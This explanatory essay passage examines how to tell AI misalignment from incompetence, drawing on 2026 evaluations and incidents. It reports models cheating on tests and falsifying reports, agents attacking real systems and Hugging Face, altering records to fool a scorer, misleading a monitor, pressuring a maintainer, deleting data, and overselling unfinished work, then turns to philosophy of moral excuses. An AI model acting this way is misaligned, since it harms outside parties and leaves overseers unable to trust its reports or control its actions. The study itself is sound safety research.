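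The models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought, so many attempts left no such evidence. In those cases, the investigator has to change the instructions or the scoring and see whether the models' behavior changes.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, but AISI found no clear trend in either direction between capability and the rate of cheating, within or across developers. If capability made goal-based failure more common, the strongest models should have cheated most. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influence cheating.

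Other comparisons give mixed results. Rogero cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, with Claude models as the exception. In METR's June 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model evaluated with the same setup.

By December 2026, some of the most capable models were among those that cheated least. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2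 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating could be carelessness. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the definition includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling the scorer. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. It might have done so because it wanted to finish the task regardless of the harm, or because it failed to check who needed the file. The high cheating rates of some models may include a good deal of incompetence.

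Training is a more promising explanation than capability itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with rewards to reason through problems. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training used code.

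Even here, part of the increase may come from new ability rather than a stronger tendency to cheat, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat at all. Comparing each model with itself at different levels of reasoning effort is a cleaner test. All six models tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If cheating were purely a reflex, we might expect more reasoning to reduce it.

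The evidence from 2026 does not support a general claim that goal-based failures become more common as models become more capable. But the cheating that still happens may be harder to excuse if misunderstandings of the rules have declined faster than knowing violations.

A low rate of cheating in tests may also exaggerate how much the tendency to cheat has weakened, since a more capable model has fewer occasions to cheat. According to Rogero, Thaman's benchmark showed that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than elsewhere. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark still in development, the model hardly ever seemed to cheat in most of the environments. In some runs that the automatic grader had flagged, the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected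 a fault in the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from the ones Fable 5.2 had reported.

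## How the 2026 cybersecurity test incidents were reclassified from mistakes to misalignment

A model's account of itself can also mislead the company that built it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model). Anthropic was attributing the break-ins to inability, on the grounds that the models had lacked a crucial piece of information.

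The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. When the models reached real systems, they mostly wrote in their chain of thought that these belonged to the exercise. Anthropic accepted that they believed this and thought they had come to the false belief "arguably reasonably".

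If that was right, better-sealed tests and clearer prompts would solve most of the problem. Anthropic's one reservation about the models themselves was that Claude Mythos 5 had gone further than the company wanted, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

### Why Anthropic changed its view

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

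The full reassessment came on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed when its only evidence was their own statements. It now attributed their conduct to biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing the task even when this could cause harm).

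Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide what they did. The misalignment it described was a tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other people's interests.

The investigators used four methods. They read the chain of thought, and they asked follow-up questions by cutting a recorded run short and inserting a message from a human. They also used resampling, rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with edited information, to see whether its behaviour changed. They examined the models' internal activity with two tools. One turns the activity into a descriptive paragraph, and the other scores how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

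The first two methods depend on a model knowing why it acted and saying so honestly. The other two don't, but they are harder to interpret because the descriptions of internal activity can be invented, and a rerun keeps the model's earlier misconduct in the record, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic used language models to grade most results, so it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

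### What correcting a belief can show

Suppose someone drives off in a stranger's car because it looks like their own, then notices that the number plate is wrong. If it was an honest mistake, they will stop. The mistake doesn't explain why they would keep driving after noticing.

Resampling lets an investigator run the same test on a model. If a false belief caused an action, correcting the belief should change the action. The investigator has to check that the model took in the correction, and that the correction addressed the belief thought to have caused the action. The correction should also contain only information and no instructions, because a model may follow a new instruction whatever it believes.

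Anthropic made several such corrections. The table shows how often each model carried on from a point in its own incident.

| Model | Change to the record | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live and not a replica | about 45% | 0% by the original route |
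| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |

### Mythos 5 and the demand for certainty

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. Mythos 5 then entered one firm's database. Early in the run, it had written that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

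In one experiment, the investigators went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to this plan and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. It noticed them, since the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. If it had gone ahead only in reruns where it did not raise that possibility, the rate should have fallen from 45 to about 6 per cent.

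Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the host was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief about the host therefore affected its conduct, and it does not seem to have been indifferent to whether it attacked real systems. But it lacked caution. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a stage gun is loaded should not fire it, and how sure an agent must be that the danger is real before it stops is part of its disposition.

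When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent.

Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing in the record was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw it in the other two incidents too. The model may have been set on continuing, or it may have given too little weight to anything but the latest text, as agents often do in long sessions. In the second case, some of its persistence would be a performance failure rather than misalignment.

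### Two models with better excuses

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was authorised to use the system it attacked. In four separate runs, after failing to find the flag on its intended target, it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. It wrote that the website and its users were real, so more evidence of this made no difference. But when the investigators asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, apparently because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

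The notice that access was not permitted corrected that belief, and Opus 4.7 then attacked much less often. In most of the remaining attacks it only read public pages or users' data, and the rate of more aggressive actions, such as altering data, fell from 21 to 2 per cent. Some of this drop may be due to obedience, because a notice forbidding access is partly an order.

A mistaken belief therefore explains Opus 4.7's conduct better than Mythos 5's. But Opus 4.7 made little effort to avoid the mistake. It raised the question of ownership or permission in 1.5 per cent of reruns. When asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

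The third model, an internal one that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the task when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. It then used roughly 50,000 tokens to reason about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It broke into a neighbouring system, later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

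This case had seemed reassuring in July, when Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model stopped once it realised its error, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when investigators reran the model from the moment it recognised the error, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

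The reruns did not show that the model had faked its mistake. When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped, and when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it always stopped. In another experiment, they gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in a fourth incident that Anthropic found in August, had tried eight times to abandon its task, but a software fault prevented it. For these two models, the design of the test accounts for more of what went wrong.

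### Whether the false belief was honest

The belief-correction test shows whether a belief affected an action, but not how the model formed that belief. A model that believes whatever lets it finish the task would stop when corrected, but its users should still worry about that tendency.

To test for this, the investigators gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly described the incoming evidence as real for only 1 per cent of its actions. The gap was smaller for the internal model during the period when it was weighing the question. Fresh copies took 66 per cent of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, while the original had done so for 31 per cent.

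Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access, and someone asked them the question directly. A model that trusted its prompt had good reason to doubt at first that it was on the real internet, but that doubt should not have lasted. If the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign was twice as likely on the real internet, seven independent signs would make the real internet the more likely explanation. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven signs, although many were not independent.

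Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions. By its 250th action, this had fallen to about 15 per cent, even though the evidence that the systems were real kept growing. It acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the investigators described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

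Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these, the description of its internal activity contained a sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as a weak hint, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Evidence from training is more useful because it separates disposition from ability. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. It released the other version, which its staff found more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it finished training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.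 Both started from the same half-trained model, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the gap. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and it notes that models train largely in simulations and so may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident with the model's chain of thought included, and about 50 per cent with it removed. The model's explanation that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well.

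### The Institute's edited summaries

In late July, Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), during a security exercise that the Institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

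AISI had deliberately given these models internet access. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its scope, but the agent also exceeded that scope in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. At first, AISI could not tell to what extent the agent thought the scenario was fictional.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported a more demanding version of the belief-correction test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They stopped the recorded run when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had the usual software summarise its work so far. They then applied up to 16 edits to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue in a simulated environment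 or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It gave correct answers more often as the researchers added edits, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly worked much better than the 16 edits had.

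This looks worse than Anthropic's result, where one plain statement was enough to stop the upload. The placement of the correction may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its correction in the latest output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of earlier work, alongside other material that Mythos 5 could read as contradicting it.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted against their own answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Models can often recognise a right answer without acting on it, so these replies do not prove that the models were making that judgement while they attacked. The chain of thought is better evidence, but only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained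 explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered that harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so its designers must control the maintainer, but this assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

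Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of reasoning ability does not explain them well. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad.

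AISI (2026) also makes the label of misalignment easier to apply by defining alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 failed by that definition, whatever it believed. The edited summaries support the narrower and more serious claim that its beliefs do not explain its conduct.

### A hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges to see how common such attacks were. Each challenge named an allowed target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

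| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

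GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it thought an attack would not work, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Its lack of skill hid a bad disposition. The researchers think this may partly explain why attempts became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the two later OpenAI models.

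The later Anthropic models broke that pattern. They also did better in Anthropic's own simulations of its incidents, where Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Greater capability evidently does not have to bring more of this behaviour.

### How far the Institute's results can be trusted

The gap between what models say and what they do depends on the question they are asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A model that says an attack would cause harm may be agreeing with a suggestion in the question.

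The experiments were also simulations, and a model that realises this is right to call its targets simulated. In 89 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the edited summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol said so in 24 per cent of runs and the other models in fewer than 10 per cent. Even so, a model's claim that its environment is simulated is weak evidence that it is. OpenAI has reported that a model reasoned this way in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

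A model can also look better than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether those models had better dispositions or were better at recognising tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised unevenly, teaching the model to answer questions about harm correctly but having less effect on how it behaves during long, difficult tasks. Training that rewards finished tasks may also favour reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions. The researchers had no access to the details of the training, so both ideas remain hypotheses. If these hypotheses are right, teaching Mythos 5 more about what is harmful would not solve the problem, because it can already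 give the right answer when asked.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Ignorance was a much weaker excuse for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

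According to METR, the models seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it and researched how to alter the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained some small falsification.

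As far as METR knows, the agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not implemented that check. Correcting this belief would probably have removed their reason to attack Hugging Face, but it would not have made them honest, since they could have submitted the flags they already had. METR's account has gaps, because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the attempts to falsify records are hard to explain as confusion about what was allowed, because an agent that thinks its conduct is acceptable has little reason to hide it from the scorer.

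## Sorting failures reported from everyday use

The investigators of the 2026 incidents could read full logs and rerun the models with edited evidence. When a user posts a screenshot of an agent that has just deleted their files, outsiders can do neither. They see part of one session, which the user picked because it was alarming, and have to guess the cause from that.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to sort such reports in bulk. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned without being covert, such as an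 agent openly disobeying.

A cheap language model discarded most of the posts and left 183,420, which the study calls transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of them from 0 to 9, and 895, fewer than one in 200, had credible enough evidence to score at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

### A rule that favours ordinary error

A post can score 5 only if it includes a transcript or screenshot and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an ordinary error. The scoring model is prompted to choose the lower score when two seem to fit, and to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. This application of Hanlon's razor is sensible for a search that starts with millions of posts, because even a small share of misread bugs would outnumber the real cases.

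The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The model therefore applies the rule much as the experts do. But the experts didn't know the true causes either, so the check can't show how often the rule gives the right answer.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify. One scored 8 and none scored 9. With a threshold of 6, the study would have reported 182 incidents.

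The examples also vary in how well they rule out incompetence. In one, OpenAI's Codex noted in its chain of thought that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. That is fairly good evidence, because Codex noted the restriction before breaking it. In another, Opus 4.6 said twice that it had saved a user's files to disk when it had only kept them in its context. The study lists this as strategic deception, but an agent that had confused its context with the disk would have said the same thing. Several other examples rely on what a model admitted when a user confronted it, and models sometimes confess to things they did not do.

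### What rose between October and March

The monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

It would be more useful to compare with the number of agent sessions, but the study did not have that figure. Suppose people run 10 million sessions a month and agents accidentally destroy data in one of every 100,000. There would be 100 accidents a month. If use grew fivefold, there would be 500, even though the agents were no worse. Several widely used agents came out during the study, including the open-source framework OpenClaw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting or changes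 in the models' dispositions could each have contributed.

The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) calls the July figure a record, although the original study counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Both could be right if the Observatory now counts by calendar month. The figures depend on people noticing a failure and posting about it on X, and most people who did so in 2026 were software developers, as Eastern Eye (2026) reports.

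### How a changing default creates a trend

Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred. They expect the boundary to shift as models improve, because limited capability will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour. They recommend that future monitoring track whether a growing share of incidents looks strategic rather than mistaken.

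The expectation is reasonable, but it becomes circular if investigators build it into the scoring. Suppose they receive 1,000 reports every month, of which 20 clearly show an agent knowingly breaking a rule, 300 are ambiguous and 680 are plain errors. The models never change, but the investigators gradually become less willing to accept inability as an excuse.

| Share of ambiguous reports counted as incidents | Incidents that month |
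|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 30% | 110 |
| 50% | 170 |

The count rises more than eightfold, and it seems to confirm the belief that made the investigators relax the rule.

This did not happen openly in the study, where one model scored every post with the same prompt. But the scoring depended on whether an ordinary error was the less plausible explanation, and the model's input often showed which AI system was involved. If the model was less likely to attribute newer systems' failures to ordinary error, the default would have drifted without anyone rewriting it. Hiding the system's name and the date from the scorer would reduce this risk, and rescoring old posts after any change to the rule would keep scores comparable across months.

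Never changing the default also has a drawback. If inability explains fewer of the ambiguous cases each year, a fixed rule will misclassify more and more goal-based failures as errors. Publishing the ambiguous cases as a separate category would be better, because readers could then apply their own default.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a software company's live database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database held more than 1,200 executive records and that the agent deleted it during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit had to update its agent afterwards.

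This looks worse than a simple accident because the agent violated a standing instruction, the freeze. But at least four explanations fit the summary.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The agent did not understand that the freeze covered the database | It would make the same mistake in other sessions, and a clearer instruction would stop it |
| It took the live database for a test copy | Its notes from before the deletion might say so, and a clear label would stop it |
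| It had lost track of the freeze | The instruction would be far back in the session or missing from a summary, and a reminder would usually stop it |
| It tended to put finishing its task ahead of the freeze | It might mention the freeze and carry on, and would break it more often when it stood in the way of the task |

To choose between the four explanations, an investigator would need to know where the freeze instruction appeared, what the agent had seen about the database, what task it was doing and what it wrote before it ran the command. It would also help to know how many Replit sessions went through a freeze without harm. An apology from the agent would add little, since the agent could apologize under any of the four explanations.

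The case also shows how hard it is to count incidents from posts. The study lists five separate Replit incidents, but it describes one as a later report of the database deletion and another as a follow-up to a different case, in which the agent wiped a codebase. A third is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The deletion itself happened before the study period began.

A different deletion is easier to explain. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear the cache, and it ran a delete command on the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder. The user lost years of photographs and client work. Wiping the drive didn't advance the task or serve any obvious goal, so a misread instruction or a wrong file path is a better explanation. But the agent also didn't ask for confirmation. If it habitually skips that step, that disposition made the mistake much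 more harmful.

The study counts the Antigravity case as an incident, even though it says capability limitations may explain such deletions better. Under its own rule, a case like that should have scored below 5.

### Agents that oversell their work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that current models are misaligned in mundane ways. In his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

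Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its operations could overlap and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's report described the old versions as kept for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, its answer was no.

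As with the invoicing agent, the difficulty of the task excuses the unfinished work better than it excuses the report. Greenblatt also noticed that the models tended to skip parts that were tricky and where a failure would be hard to see, and that they almost never volunteered doubts about their own work. An agent that had merely lost track should sometimes report less than it had done, although users might not notice when it did. When Greenblatt set up software that let the agent stop only after it said it had completed a checklist, the agent sometimes said so falsely.

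He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and describes it as a jumble of habits and motivated reasoning that scored well in training. He does not think it amounts to a coherent goal or deliberate sabotage. He mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

Greenblatt's own caveats weaken the case somewhat. He chooses unusually hard tasks and often leaves agents to work on them unsupervised for long periods. He says it is unclear how much of the problem is one of capability in many of his examples. When an agent quietly relaxes a difficult requirement, for instance, he suspects that it partly fails to understand why the requirement matters. The models made their admissions in answer to direct questions, and he acknowledges that they may not have had the understanding shown in those answers readily available while they worked.

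He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. The forecast applies to tasks that are as hard for new models as his tasks were for the old ones, so a model that does better on last year's tasks would not confirm it.

One reply accepts most of this but argues that inability may be the more serious danger because it is less visible. People notice overselling even on fairly easy tasks, which gives developers a reason to fix it. If they succeed, and models sincerely try to solve very hard problems that are still beyond them, the solutions could look right to users and to the models themselves. Asking a model directly would no longer reveal the failure, because the model would not know about it. Such failures would rarely appear in a collection of screenshots, so a fall in reported incidents would not mean that the work had become reliable.

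### When training produces the poor work

The same failure can be explained by incompetence or by misalignment. The Thing of Things blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may aim well but have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one. In the second case, better aim would make the drone more dangerous.

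The essay applies this to invented facts. Not knowing a fact is an inability, but stating a guess as fact is a disposition learned in training. Suppose training gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so training favours a guess however unsure the model is. If each wrong answer lost the model a point, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

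Training may also create an inability. Greenblatt found that agents avoid testing their programs end to end. He guesses that they learned to associate failed tests with low reward, though he also blames poor engineering judgement. An agent that avoids such tests will not find out that its program is broken, so it may sincerely report that the program works. If Greenblatt's guess is right, training is partly responsible for that ignorance.

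A commenter on the essay objected that its view would count any departure from ideal behaviour as misalignment, making the word useless. But distinguishing misalignment from incompetence is still useful if it predicts what would fix a failure. For example, teaching a model more facts gives it fewer occasions to guess, but it will still guess about whatever it doesn't know, whereas changing the reward should make it less likely to guess in those cases.

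Sources disagree about how to classify invented facts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats them as ordinary errors, while Thing of Things treats them as misalignment. The scoring prompt used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues excludes them unless they seem to serve a goal. These three approaches could therefore produce very different counts from the same month of failures.

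### What an incident report would need

CSIS recommends common templates for reporting misaligned behaviour and wants developers to preserve audit logs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the company's process for disclosing cases and included six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. To justify attributing a failure to a model's disposition, a report would have to address each step of the argument from the model's ability to that disposition.

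| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Could the system have done better? | The exact model and the software around it, and how often it succeeds in similar sessions |
| Did it know what to do? | All its instructions, including the developer's, and everything its tools showed it before the act |
| Was it an accident? | The position of the key facts in the session, any summaries that replaced earlier text, and reruns with those facts restored |
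| What was it disposed to pursue? | What it wrote before the act, kept separate from later explanations, and whether its behaviour changes when the checks or rewards change |

Users can supply some of this information. In the study's highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like that. This made it much less likely that the agent had simply followed instructions.

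Success rates are harder to obtain because calculating them requires records of the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, and usually only the developer has those. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can look for failures in real conversations by studying how users respond. Professional programmers also have useful logs, but confidentiality often prevents them from posting transcripts, so a reporting system that accepted only public evidence would miss many of the best-documented cases.

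## Inability and ignorance as moral excuses

An investigator can find out why a system failed without deciding whether it deserves blame. People often treat these as one question because "it couldn't do it" and "it didn't know" can both explain a failure and excuse it. Philosophers have long debated when such excuses work for human beings, and on most of their accounts, showing that a person knew better is not enough to reject them.

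An act can be wrong even when the person who did it has an excuse. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) gives the example of a kleptomaniac who steals a bar of chocolate. The theft is wrong, but our indignation naturally fades when we learn that a psychological disorder interferes with her self-control.

Inability excuses because people have a duty to do something only if they can do it, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can." A bystander who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but may still have a duty to shout for help. Similarly, if the invoicing agent lacked the skill to fix the rounding error, it could still have told the developer that a test had failed.

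A model may have had the capacity to act differently even though its output follows from its weights, its input and the random draws that pick each token. Human actions have causes too. Rosen points out that a sugar cube in an airtight jar is still soluble, even though it cannot dissolve there. Similarly, a thief may have the capacity not to steal even if the laws of nature made the theft inevitable. Investigators look for this kind of capacity by changing a model's circumstances and seeing whether it acts differently.

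### Knowing what is right and being able to do it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that we should punish people only if they had the normal capacities to obey the law when they acted, and a fair opportunity to use them. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) apply this to moral blame as well, and divide these capacities into two kinds. A responsible person must be able to recognise that an act is wrong and to act on that recognition.

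Showing that an agent knew better rebuts only the claim that it could not tell right from wrong. Brink and Nelkin mention Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who had great difficulty acting on his own judgements about what he ought to do after an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, thought most people now accept that someone can know what they are doing, control their muscles and still be unable to resist an urge. He traced the opposite view, that knowledge is enough, to Plato's doctrine that virtue is knowledge.

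People who have both capacities and fail to use them have no excuse. Brink and Nelkin argue that if this failure were an excuse, we could never blame anyone for weakness of will or deliberate wrongdoing. We therefore need to tell "can't" from "won't", which is difficult for an observer. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's theory cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that an act is wrong. Someone may be able to tell right from wrong in general and still not know that a particular act is wrong.

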